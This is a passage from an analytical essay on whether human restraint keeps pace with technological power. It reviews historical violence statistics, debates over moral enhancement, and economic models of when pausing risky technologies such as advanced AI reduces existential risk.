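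Nazaretyan's total for all violence in the 20th century is higher than his own figures imply. He says that wars, repression and everyday violence killed similar numbers, which would make the total 3 to 3.6%, or 300 to 360 million people. Yet he puts it at up to 4 or 5%, or 400 to 500 million. Even the lower total is probably too high. If everyday killings equalled war deaths, the homicide rate would have averaged 33 to 40 per 100,000 people a year, assuming an average world population of 3 billion. Recent United Nations estimates put the rate at around 6.

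He also writes that the Thirty Years' War killed 80 to 90% of adult men in Central Europe. Historians more often estimate that the German lands lost 15 to 35% of their whole population, mostly to disease and hunger. Exaggerating the death tolls of old wars makes any later decline in war deaths look larger.

Nazaretyan's figures for Europe, where weapons advanced fastest, are better evidence that restraint can fall behind power than anything in his world totals. Europe's war deaths rose from about 5.5 million in the 19th century to more than 70 million in the 20th, while its population, counted his way, roughly doubled. The share of Europeans who died in war therefore rose more than sixfold, an increase that world averages obscure.

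### If the death rate has fallen

If Nazaretyan is right that the rate of violent death has fallen over thousands of years while weapons have improved, then restraint has kept up with power in the long run, or even overtaken it. That is close to the opposite of premise 2. He reconciles the two by arguing that the lag is temporary. In his account, a new technology upsets the balance between power and restraint, a crisis follows, and the societies that survive have developed better restraints.

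Nazaretyan did not conclude that people should slow technology. Korotayev (2008), in *Book review*, reports that Nazaretyan thought calls for nuclear disarmament were mostly counterproductive. Nazaretyan believed that societies had always regained their balance by raising restraint to the level of their technology, and that giving up advanced weapons had only been a local and provisional measure. Korotayev calls this "a very risky statement". Nazaretyan accepted that past survival did not guarantee future survival, and he worried that small groups would soon be able to afford very destructive weapons.

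The long decline is also less simple than he believed. Rutar (2024), in *Establishing an inverted U-shaped pattern of violence and war*, finds that violence rose when people settled down and fell again under states. In one dataset, 1.7% of almost 13,000 skeletons from before farming show signs of violent death, compared with 5.2% of almost 12,000 from early farming communities. Anthropologists' records suggest about 122 violent deaths a year per 100,000 nomadic foragers, and roughly 380 to 490 for stateless societies as a whole. Between 1400 and 2000, conflicts killed about 19 people per 100,000 a year worldwide, not counting murders. Rutar warns that all these figures are rough. Some of the stateless peoples had already come under outside control, and some of the records omit deaths in war.

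If the pattern is real, the deadliest period began with settled life and hierarchy and in many places lasted for thousands of years, until states suppressed private killing. This delay looks more like a lag in institutions than in morals. A king who hangs murderers and forbids feuds, usually for his own benefit, can lower the death rate without making his subjects kinder.

States have not steadily reduced deaths in conflict since then. Rutar's 15-year averages of these deaths peaked at 164 per 100,000 people a year in the first half of the 17th century, 29 in the second half of the 19th and 175 in the first half of the 20th. From 2000 to 2022 they stayed at about 1 or below. The most disputed part of the record is whether the fall since 1945 is a lasting change or a lucky interval.

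### The long peace

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known case for a decline in violence in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). He argued that most kinds of violence had fallen, including tribal raids, murder, slavery and torture, and that wars between great powers had stopped after 1945. Pinker estimated that 0.7% of people in the 20th century died in battle. In *Response to the book review symposium*, he says that even tripling or quadrupling this figure to include famine and disease would barely narrow the gap with stateless societies. The result would be 2.1 to 2.8%, roughly twice Nazaretyan's share. Much of the difference arises because Pinker divided by the roughly 6 billion people who died during the century, while Nazaretyan divided by the roughly 10 billion who lived in it.

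In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) reject the idea that such figures reveal a trend. They studied 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. A few enormous wars account for so many of the deaths that an average over several quiet decades is a poor guide to the risk. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) explains this with an analogy. If Americans' heights varied the way war deaths do but kept their current average, most people would be tiny, nearly 60,000 would be as tall as the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building, so someone measuring people in a random order could go a long time without meeting a giant.

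In Cirillo and Taleb's data, conflicts that killed more than 5 million people came 93 years apart on average. If such wars happen at random and the risk never changes, the chance of having none for 60 years is about 52% (e^(−60/93) ≈ 0.52). Adjusting older conflicts for the growth of world population makes them larger, so more of them pass the 5 million threshold. The average gap then shrinks to 35 years, and the chance of 60 years without such a war falls to about 18%. The adjustment makes the peace stronger evidence that the risk has fallen, but luck could still explain it.

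They also estimated the average death toll if wars could be larger than any so far, up to killing the whole human population. For the large conflicts they concentrated on, it was about twice the historical average. A war that killed a tenth of today's 8.2 billion people would cause seven or eight times as many deaths as Nazaretyan counted for all the wars of the 20th century, enough to reverse Pinker's trend.

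Clauset reached a similar result for wars between states. Large wars, with at least 26,625 battle deaths, began every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939 and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. He then simulated many histories in which the underlying risk never changed, and 62% of them contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. He calculated that the peace would have to continue for about another hundred years before anyone could distinguish it from chance by the usual statistical standard.

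This doesn't prove that the risk stayed the same. A test that needs another century of data would miss many real improvements, and Clauset rules out only a dramatic one. Other methods find a change. *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) used the whole range of war sizes rather than concentrating on the largest, and found that 1950 was the most likely point at which wars between states became less deadly. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) found changes around 1910 and 1950, and others around the 1830s and 1994.

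The choice of measure matters as much as the method. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) found no decline in the size of wars, but some evidence that the risk of dying in battle fell from 1947. Clauset objects that world population has grown so much in two centuries that dividing deaths by it nearly always makes violence seem to fall. This is a good objection to using the share killed as a measure of restraint, because population growth in one country does not make leaders in another more peaceful. The share killed is still the better measure of how much danger an average person is in.

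In *Fooled by Belligerence*, a reply to an essay by Taleb, Pinker says he was describing the past, not making a forecast. Besides citing death counts, he points out that developed countries shortened military service and that their governments stopped planning to fight one another. It is hard to believe that France and Germany are as likely to go to war now as they were in 1910. Some of his other evidence has since become weaker, including his observation, made before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, that territorial conquest had almost vanished.

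Recent figures are worse. NPR's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows* (2026) reports that researchers at Uppsala University counted eight conflicts between states in 2025, the most since their data begin in 1946. Organised violence killed about 244,600 people that year, or roughly 3 per 100,000. According to Bianet's *Devletler arası çatışmalar 1946’dan bu yana en yüksek seviyede*, a Turkish report on the same data, 2022 was the only deadlier year since 1994. Neither a few bad years nor a few good decades are enough to establish whether violence is in decline.

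Pinker wrote in his reply that war may have become less likely while the worst imaginable war has become more destructive, and both sides could accept this. Restraint could then have improved a great deal and still be inadequate. Premise 2 is easier to defend in that form than as a claim that people restrain themselves no better than their ancestors did, although we can't tell from a death rate how much restraint would be enough.

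### What survivors can learn from survival

Nazaretyan writes that humans have survived because they adapted their self-control to their growing power, and he lists seven turning points at which this happened, the last unfinished. But only a species that survived can compile such a list. This selection effect is stronger than the one in the arms-race data because nobody can add the missing cases.

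If 1,000 inhabited planets each faced six crises that could wipe out their populations, and each had a 90% chance of surviving each crisis, about 531 would get through all six (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). If the chance were 50%, about 16 would. Historians on any surviving planet would find the same record of six crises and six escapes, and could easily credit their ancestors' wisdom, but they could not tell from the record alone which odds their ancestors had faced.

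Philosophers disagree about whether humanity's survival is evidence that the risk of catastrophe was low. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that people underestimate disasters that could have prevented observers from existing, a bias they called the "anthropic shadow". In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), Teruji Thomas argues that there is no such bias. One reason to agree is that a planet is much more likely to have historians if its odds of avoiding disaster were good, so the existence of historians may itself be evidence that those odds were good. The dispute matters less for the Cold War, because a nuclear war would probably have left people to record it, so its absence is ordinary evidence about the risk.

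Researchers can reduce the selection effect by studying disasters that did not kill everyone, since failed societies left behind ruins and surviving neighbours. They can also study false alarms, such as the nuclear ones of 1979 and 1983, in which luck rather than restraint may have prevented disaster. The selection effect makes a long record of survival weaker evidence that the odds were good, but it is not itself evidence that they were bad.

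### Persson and Savulescu's case for moral enhancement

Persson and Savulescu argue from human psychology and modern weapons, so their case doesn't depend on a historical trend. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they begin by claiming that harming people is easier than helping them. A driver can kill a dozen pedestrians in a few seconds. Hardly anyone has the chance to save a dozen lives that quickly, because a dozen people would already have to be in danger and the rescuer would need the means to help. A living body also depends on many things going right, and an attacker has to disrupt only one.

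The claim is probably true of what individuals can do on their own. Vaccines are an exception, since a few researchers can save millions of people. But eradicating smallpox took years of work by health workers in many countries, whereas one person might be able to release the virus.

Their next premise is that human morality evolved in small groups with simple tools. People care most about relatives and acquaintances, and about the near future. They feel more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they fail to prevent, and, as Anders had noticed, their sympathy does not grow in proportion to the number of victims. These tendencies did little damage when nobody could affect strangers on another continent. Persson and Savulescu think they now make people slow to act on climate change, which results from the actions of billions and gradually harms distant people.

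The last premise is that technology is putting weapons of mass destruction within reach of small groups. In 1995 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The attack shows that a private group could make such a weapon, but also that killing on a huge scale was still difficult, even for a sect with trained chemists and plenty of money.

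Wider access could be dangerous even if almost everyone is decent. Suppose one person in a million would use a weapon capable of killing millions. The chance that at least one person would use it is about 0.1% if 1,000 people have access, and about 63% if a million do. Persson and Savulescu conclude that ordinary moral education is too slow and uncertain to meet this danger alone, and that scientists should look for drugs or genetic treatments that strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They also think democracies may have to accept more surveillance.

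The same arithmetic counts against their remedy. If a treatment halved the proportion of people willing to use the weapon, the chance of its use with a million people having access would fall only from 63% to 39%. Cutting the number with access to 100,000 would lower the chance to about 10% without changing anyone's character. The people who most needed the treatment would be the least likely to volunteer. Making it compulsory would require governments to decide which motives their citizens should have, and the people in those governments would be just as imperfect. The philosopher John Harris objected that moral virtue requires the freedom to do wrong.

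No such treatment exists yet. Persson and Savulescu discussed the hormone oxytocin, but in some experiments it made people more generous mainly towards their own group, which is the bias Persson and Savulescu want to overcome. Other researchers have found many oxytocin results hard to reproduce.

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell accept that morality evolved but think Persson and Savulescu misunderstand what evolution produced. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), they argue that human moral psychology is flexible. People tend to become suspicious of outsiders and exclude them when they see signs of threat, such as disease, scarcity or attack, but can extend moral concern much further in safer and richer conditions. Opponents of slavery, campaigners for women's rights and the first reformers to outlaw cruelty to animals had much the same genes as earlier generations. Buchanan and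 Powell therefore credit institutions and culture for moral progress, and regard biomedical enhancement as at most a supplement.

Their reply is persuasive about the speed of moral change, and it undermines the idea that moral lag is part of human nature. It is less persuasive about small groups, because a society can abolish slavery and still contain a few people who would release a virus. But a society can restrain them by controlling dangerous materials and detecting plots, so this part of the problem is also more institutional than moral.

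### Whether danger produces moral change

Buchanan and Powell's theory implies that fear will usually narrow a society's sympathies, whereas Nazaretyan thinks that the greatest moral advances were responses to crises. His main example is the spread of iron weapons from the 12th and 11th centuries BC. Iron was cheaper than bronze, so rulers could arm ordinary men, and battles became so bloody that they threatened the most advanced states. He argues that this crisis led to the "Axial" changes of the middle of the first millennium BC, when the Buddha, Confucius, Socrates and the Hebrew prophets taught people to judge their own conduct by universal ideas of good and evil.

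By his own dates, this response took more than 500 years, and it was less complete than he suggests. He says commanders stopped boasting about how many enemies they had killed, citing Cyrus of Persia, who took Babylon in 539 BC and presented himself as its defender. But centuries later, Roman generals reportedly had to kill at least 5,000 enemies in one battle to qualify for a triumph.

In a 2019 *Nature* paper, Harvey Whitehouse, Peter Turchin and others used the Seshat databank to test part of the idea. They studied religions whose gods or other supernatural forces punish people for wronging one another. Some scholars had argued that such beliefs made large societies possible by helping strangers trust each other. Whitehouse and his colleagues compared 414 societies from 30 regions and concluded that the beliefs usually appeared after societies had become large, typically with about a million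 people.

Bret Beheim and colleagues then found that 61% of the entries on these beliefs were missing, mostly for smaller societies. The analysis had treated these gaps as evidence that the beliefs were absent, a serious mistake because early societies without writing could have had moralising gods and left no record of them. When the critics used only the known entries, the order reversed and the gods came first. The authors retracted the paper in 2021.

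The Seshat team collected new data, with more detailed measures of belief, and in 2022 again reported that moralising religion had not driven the growth of large societies. A related study by Turchin and colleagues tested several possible causes of moralising religion and found that warfare between groups, measured mainly through military technology such as cavalry, helped predict it. This gives Nazaretyan some support, since more dangerous warfare seems to have come before a new form of restraint. The retraction is a reason for caution, because the evidence for early beliefs is still thin. Belief in a god who punishes theft and betrayal within the group may also make the group better at fighting outsiders, so these religions could have reduced violence inside a society while increasing it outside.

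Studies of living people support this. In 2011, Michelle Gelfand and colleagues compared 33 countries and found stricter social norms in those with a history of invasion, disaster or scarcity. A 2016 review by Michal Bauer and colleagues found that people who had experienced war violence tended to become more cooperative, though mainly with their own group. Danger can evidently produce restraint, but often the kind Bergson called closed, which does little to protect outsiders.

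The results also vary from one disaster to the next. Nazaretyan credits the Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648, with saving Europe from the worst religious wars for two and a half centuries. By Rutar's figures, however, conflict killed 83 per 100,000 people a year worldwide in the first half of the 18th century and 68 in the first half of the 19th. After the First World War, governments founded the League of Nations, but fascist movements also recruited veterans who had learned to admire violence. After the Second World War, governments adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and new Geneva Conventions within four years. France and West Germany also began to merge the industries they would have needed to fight each other.

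Nazaretyan thinks that governments learned caution from the atomic bomb in a similar way. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people, and everyone who later controlled nuclear weapons knew what they did to a city. Nobody could learn this way from a weapon whose first use killed nearly everyone, so restraint would have to come beforehand, from smaller accidents or from imagining a disaster that had never happened.

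## When slowing down lowers the danger

If people need to develop restraint before they first use a technology, delaying the technology could give them time to do so. But while they wait, they remain exposed to existing dangers, so a delay makes them safer only if it removes more danger than it adds.

### State risk and transition risk

Bostrom explained this trade-off in *Superintelligence* (2014) by distinguishing state risk from transition risk. A state risk lasts as long as a society stays in a particular state, so the total risk grows with time. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029 if nobody deflects it. Keeping nuclear missiles on alert also creates a state risk, because every year brings new chances of a false alarm like those of 1979 and 1983.

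A transition risk comes from passing from one condition to another. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. That danger ended with the test. Delaying the test by a year would not have made it more dangerous, and the physicists could have used the time to check their calculations again.

If a society faces only a state risk, and a new technology could end it, the society should hurry. A society that is safe now but faces a dangerous transition can wait without becoming less safe. The choice is harder when a technology might end existing dangers but also cause a disaster when people first use it.

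### How long to wait

Suppose, for illustration, that existing dangers have a 0.2% chance of destroying humanity each year. A new technology would end those dangers but has a 10% chance of destroying humanity when people first use it. If they use it immediately, the chance of survival is 90%. If they wait ten years, they have about a 98% chance of surviving the wait (0.998¹⁰ ≈ 0.98). If preparation during those years halves the technology's risk to 5%, the overall chance of survival rises to about 93% (0.98 × 0.95). If preparation cuts the risk only to 9%, the overall chance falls to about 89% (0.98 × 0.91). Waiting improves the chance of survival only if preparation cuts the technology's risk below about 8.2%.

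The table extends both cases, assuming that the transition risk keeps falling by the same proportion every ten years.

| Years of delay | Survival if transition risk halves every ten years | Survival if it falls by a tenth every ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 93.1% | 89.2% |
| 18 | 93.7% | 88.5% |
| 30 | 93.0% | 87.3% |
| 50 | 90.2% | 85.1% |
| 100 | 81.8% | 79.0% |

If preparation is fast, the safest delay is about 18 years. After that, so little transition risk remains that another year of waiting adds more danger than it removes. At a little over 50 years, the delay becomes more dangerous than no delay at all. If preparation is slow, every year of delay increases the danger.

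To put this generally, let m be the yearly background risk and r(T) the transition risk after T years of preparation:

chance of survival = e^(−mT) × (1 − r(T))

Waiting longer raises this chance as long as

−r′(T) / (1 − r(T)) > m

where −r′(T) is the yearly fall in the transition risk. Preparation must therefore lower the transition risk faster than waiting adds background risk. Dividing by 1 − r(T) allows for the fact that some of the people who survive the wait would die in the transition anyway. In the example, the transition risk has to fall by at least 0.18 percentage points in the first year. It falls by about 0.67 points with fast preparation and 0.1 with slow.

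*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) derives the same kind of condition for superintelligence. If the transition risk falls by 10% of its size each year and the background risk is 0.1% a year, people should wait until the transition risk falls to about 1%. But a government that cares mainly about its own survival will use a higher background risk. If it thought a rival had a 1% chance of destroying it each year, it would accept a transition risk of about 9%. Binder points out that spreading a safety technique could then backfire. A technique that cut the risk from 12% to 8% might persuade that government to go ahead when humanity as a whole would be safer waiting.

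Only dangers that the new technology would end belong in m. Nuclear war, for example, is no reason to hurry if it would be just as likely afterwards. Natural dangers are hardly a reason either. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural disasters have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year. The case for hurrying therefore depends on man-made dangers, which are much harder to estimate.

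Bostrom thought that the state risk of life before advanced AI was low compared with AI's transition risk. *Superintelligence 27*, an online discussion of his book, reports an objection by Kenzi Amodei based on the "Great Filter", the unknown obstacle that might explain why we see no alien civilisations. If most civilisations perish, AI may not be the usual cause, because an AI that destroyed its makers might then spread visibly through space. This is weak evidence, since the obstacle could just as well be the origin of life.

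### Growth as a way out of danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that people who worry about humanity's survival should usually want technology to advance faster. In their basic model, the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is. Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage that carries a 0.5% risk each year and lasts 40 years at the normal pace. The chance of surviving that stage is about 82%, compared with about 90% at twice the pace and 67% at half the pace. If progress stopped during the stage, catastrophe would eventually be certain. Faster progress brings the dangerous stage closer, so it can look reckless to people at the time even though it lowers the total risk.

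This argument works only if technology eventually becomes safer, and nothing in the basic model implies that it will. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add wealth to the model. They assume that technology always becomes more dangerous as it advances, but that a society can lower the risk by giving up some consumption, for instance by banning a hazardous process or paying for pandemic detection. A poor society has more urgent uses for its money. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they give up more of it for safety. The yearly risk rises and then falls, a pattern they call the existential risk Kuznets curve, which is similar to one economists have proposed for pollution.

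In one simulation, the risk to humanity's survival is 0.1% a year today and begins to fall in about 25 years, which gives humanity about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. Freezing technology at today's level for ten years would lower it by a similarly small amount (0.65 × 0.99 ≈ 0.64). But if people used those ten years to make every later year even 2.5% less risky than it would have been, the chance of survival would be slightly higher than without the freeze, so a productive delay could easily be worthwhile.

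The result depends heavily on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1 or less, people never give up enough for safety and catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, which is close to common estimates. They also assume that a society can lower its risk by spending all its new wealth on safety, without consuming less than before.

The most doubtful assumption is that governments will choose the best policy. A participant in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an early draft, objected that fear of conquest can drive states to build dangerous weapons however rich they are. The naval race before 1914 supports this objection, since Britain and Germany were among the world's richest countries. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting failure of policy could reverse their result.

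They also describe a case in which safeguards improve with time alone, however fast technology advances. Slow progress can then leave humanity some chance of survival, while faster progress reduces that chance to zero. Supporters of premise 3 seem to have a case like this in mind, and they disagree with the growth model largely about whether restraint comes with time or with wealth.

The model also changes if the danger comes from introducing technologies rather than from having them. Suppose that doubling the pace of progress multiplies the yearly risk by 2^ζ. Humanity then introduces the same technologies in half the time, so the total risk changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference, just as the danger of Russian roulette depends on the number of shots rather than the time between them. Doubling the pace raises the total risk by about 41% if ζ is 1.5 and lowers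 it by about 29% if ζ is 0.5. Nobody has measured ζ, but it might be high if people need time to learn from one technology before they introduce the next.

Good policy can make faster progress safer even when ζ is somewhat above 1. Testing sewage for new diseases, for example, protects against several biological experiments at once, so it is cheaper per experiment when more are under way. Safety equipment that each laboratory has to buy for itself does not have this advantage.

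In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the pace of progress that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may be high. This is a strong argument against permanently stopping all technological progress, but a much weaker one against slowing down, because the current pace could be faster than the safest one.

### How much risk is worth taking

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) is often more cautious, partly because his model starts from a safe present. In the model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% risk of extinction. People choose how long to use it and then keep the gains. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. A 1% risk is therefore as bad for them as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% they gain. As they get richer, life becomes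 more valuable relative to consumption, and they stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

How soon they stop depends on γ. If γ is 1, they use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer, and accept a 4% chance. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they do not use AI at all, because the expected loss (2% × 6 = 12%) exceeds the gain from the start. Jones says he made up both risk figures, so his results can help identify what matters, but not how much risk anyone should take.

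Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, similarly find that when extinction risk rises as consumption grows, people with γ above 1 should accept very little of that risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow. A high γ thus supports caution when the present is safe, because more consumption is worth little risk. When the present is already dangerous, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume, a high γ supports faster growth, because richer people will pay more for safety. Anyone using these models to argue about the pace of AI first has to decide how dangerous life without AI would be.

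Jones (2025) finds an exception if AI halves death rates. Even people with a γ of 3 would then accept a 25% risk of extinction, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption does. The deaths that AI could have prevented during a delay affect how much extinction risk is worth accepting, but not whether the delay would reduce that risk.

In Jones's original model, AI never becomes safer, so a pause could only postpone the choice. Houlden (2024) extends *The A.I. Dilemma* by allowing safety to improve during a pause. His calculations of the best pause contained an error, and with it corrected, pausing is the best choice in the model under some of the assumptions he tried.

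### Paying for safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that people will develop AI and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's annual output per person, about $85,000. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

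Jones's main calculation assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, half of which spending could remove. Spending a whole year's output would remove half of that removable risk. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for the ten years, or 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%. Jones counts only people alive today in these figures. The results also depend on how much spending reduces the risk, which nobody knows. If the risk is low and the spending ineffective, it is best to spend nothing. Even so, he finds that spending at least 1% of output is justified in most of the cases he considers.

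A participant in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggests that people can spend more on safety without changing the rate of growth. This spending can also shorten the delay that safety requires. In the worked example, if extra spending made the transition risk halve every two years instead of every ten, the best delay would shrink from about 18 years to about 8, and the chance of survival would rise from about 94% to 98%.

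The best time for a pause also depends on when researchers learn most. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the system they want to make safe. In many of the cases he models, he therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for a few months or years before wide use. His rates of progress are assumptions, and he chooses dates partly to benefit people who would otherwise die of disease or old age. But his point about learning also applies if the only goal is survival. A year's pause may achieve much less if it comes before researchers have anything to test.

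### Changing the order of technologies

Most of these models consider speeding up or slowing down technology as a whole, whereas differential technological development changes the order in which technologies arrive. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce the danger of pandemics more than changing the pace of all research. Better vaccines would reduce the background risk before new pathogens arrived and the danger from those pathogens afterwards.

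The main objection is that nobody can tell in advance which technologies will protect people. Ewing thought no nation could pervert radio, and he was wrong. Fritz Haber's method of making ammonia now helps to feed billions of people, but Germany also used it to make explosives during the First World War. Even a purely defensive technology can be dangerous. A missile shield protects cities, but a country with a good one might be more willing to strike first, and its rival would have a reason to build more missiles.

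However, the policy does not require perfect foresight. Suppose five protective and five dangerous technologies are on the way, and experts correctly identify three of each. If governments speed up whatever looks protective and delay whatever looks dangerous, they will speed up three protective technologies and two dangerous ones, and delay three dangerous technologies and two protective ones. On balance, protective technologies will arrive sooner and dangerous ones later. Speeding up what looks protective without delaying what looks dangerous is riskier, because the two dangerous technologies sped up by mistake could do more harm than the three protective ones prevent.

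This reply fails if the experts make most of their mistakes about the most dangerous technologies, which is possible because the worst ones may have no precedent. But some cases are fairly easy to judge. The United States began fitting electronic locks to nuclear weapons in the 1960s to prevent unauthorized use. Such locks are of little use to an attacker and would reduce the danger even if the number of weapons stayed the same.

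### Progress stored up during a pause

A pause could also make the eventual transition more dangerous. Bostrom warns that chips and algorithms might keep improving while AI development stands still. If the computing power a developer can buy for a given sum doubles every two years, for example, developers could buy eight times as much after a six-year pause. They could use it all at once, and AI would advance in a sudden jump instead of small steps. People would also have missed the chance to learn from weaker systems. In the extreme case, the pause would last until ordinary computers could run a dangerous system, and by then nobody could control who used it.

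The size of the jump depends on what the pause covers. According to Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a global ban to cover computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms as well as advanced AI. Even a narrower pause would probably slow the improvement of AI chips, because manufacturers design them largely for AI developers, who would buy fewer. Governments could also lift the pause gradually. If they let developers double their computing power once a year, an eightfold jump would become three doublings, with time to test systems after each.

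None of these replies removes the problem entirely. Chips for other purposes would continue to improve, and inspectors cannot track researchers' ideas the way they can count chips. A gradual return would also require governments to keep enforcing limits after the pause had officially ended.

A delay can still be worthwhile despite a jump. In the worked example, ten years of preparation cut the transition risk from 10% to 5%, and the delay was worthwhile as long as the risk stayed below about 8.2%. The delay would be a mistake only if the jump made the transition at least 64% or so more dangerous than it would otherwise have been. If preparation had cut the risk only to 8%, a much smaller jump would make the delay a mistake.

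### Whether a decade produces wisdom

The writers who wanted inner growth to catch up with technical power rarely said how long it would take. For moral growth alone to justify the wait in the worked example, it would have to cut the transition risk from 10% to about 8.2% in ten years. Nobody has measured how moral growth affects such a risk, so any evidence has to be indirect.

Moral attitudes can change within decades. In Gallup polls, American approval of marriage between Black and white people rose from 4% in 1958 to 20% in 1968 and 94% in 2021, an average of about 14 percentage points a decade. But people can become fairer to their neighbours without becoming more careful with dangerous technology, as the American nuclear arsenal grew several times over between 1958 and 1968. Attitudes can also get worse, as they did in Germany during the ten years when the Bishop of Ripon had wanted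 laboratories closed.

The evidence for safety work is better. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra found that an airline passenger's risk of death fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk halved roughly every decade, as in the favourable column of the table. But engineers and regulators achieved this partly by investigating crashes, and they could not learn that way from a technology that destroyed humanity on first use. The aviation record is therefore more encouraging for technologies that people can test on a small scale.

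Institutions can also change quickly, though they often don't. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a direct communications link within a year of the Cuban Missile Crisis, whereas injured American workers waited about half a century for compensation laws. But a government can at least set a deadline for a new law, which it can't do for moral growth.

Delay could even hold moral growth back. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, people become more careful because they are richer, without any improvement in their character. If Buchanan and Powell are right that people extend moral concern further when they feel safe and prosperous, a pause that made people poorer could lead them to care about fewer others. Bostrom similarly worries that a pause could cause a recession and lead people to see the world as a fight over limited resources.

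## Moral reasons for and against delay

A delay that improves humanity's chance of survival may still let millions of people die of diseases that the delayed technology would have cured. Whether that is acceptable depends on whose lives count and who gets to decide, and these questions cannot be settled by modelling survival. People can argue for slowing a dangerous technology on several independent grounds: its expected harm, a duty never to gamble with humanity, the lack of consent, and the time people need to develop judgement.

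### Expected harm

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Almost any passenger would refuse, because the possible loss is much larger than the gain. By the same reasoning, a technology with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive would kill 8,000 on average. If 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth in future, a figure Häggström takes from Bostrom, the average loss rises to 10 billion lives.

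These calculations multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss, and taken literally they would rule out almost any action. Even crossing a street has a tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe, just as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped start the First World War. Häggström therefore gives the calculations serious weight but does not treat them as decisive. This objection is much weaker when the probability is large, and he puts the current risk from AI at well over 10%, though that is his own judgement and nobody can reliably check it.

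The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in return for advanced AI their "Faust parameter". His own is 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new AI system separately. If developers released 35 systems and each had a 2% chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving them all would be about 49% (0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49).

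### Jonas's rule

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (first published in German in 1979), Jonas denied that a large enough benefit can justify risking humanity's survival, as an argument from expected harm would allow. He thought a person may gamble with their own life, and may even have a right to end it, but that humanity has no right to commit suicide. He concluded that people must act in ways "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life" (quoted in Bertrand, 2019, *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*).

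When experts disagree about a technology that could end humanity, Jonas wanted people to act on the bad forecast rather than the good one. He argued that the effects of modern technology reach further than anyone can predict. If people act on the bad forecast and it turns out to be wrong, they lose some benefits for a time, but mistakenly acting on the good one could end humanity.

This goes further than the precautionary principle in international law. The 1992 Rio Declaration says only that, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the alarm among AI experts is enough for the principle to apply to AI, because conclusive proof of the danger might come too late.

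Jonas's rule gives no answer when both waiting and going ahead could end humanity, so people still have to compare probabilities. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* points out that superintelligence could reduce most other risks, so delaying it could leave people exposed to engineered pathogens for longer. The rule is more useful when waiting is fairly safe and the only benefit of going ahead is greater comfort or wealth.

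Bertrand also doubts Jonas's basis for the duty. Jonas wanted to derive it from nature, arguing that living things strive to go on living and that life is therefore good, but Bertrand thinks he never established the metaphysics this argument needs. This failure matters less because most people already believe that it would be wrong to end humanity.

It is also hard to tell afterwards whether following the rule was wise, because a false alarm and a successful warning can look exactly alike. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes Jonas as writing that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming." He rightly thought it unjust to mock the alarmists when things turned out well.

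### Consent

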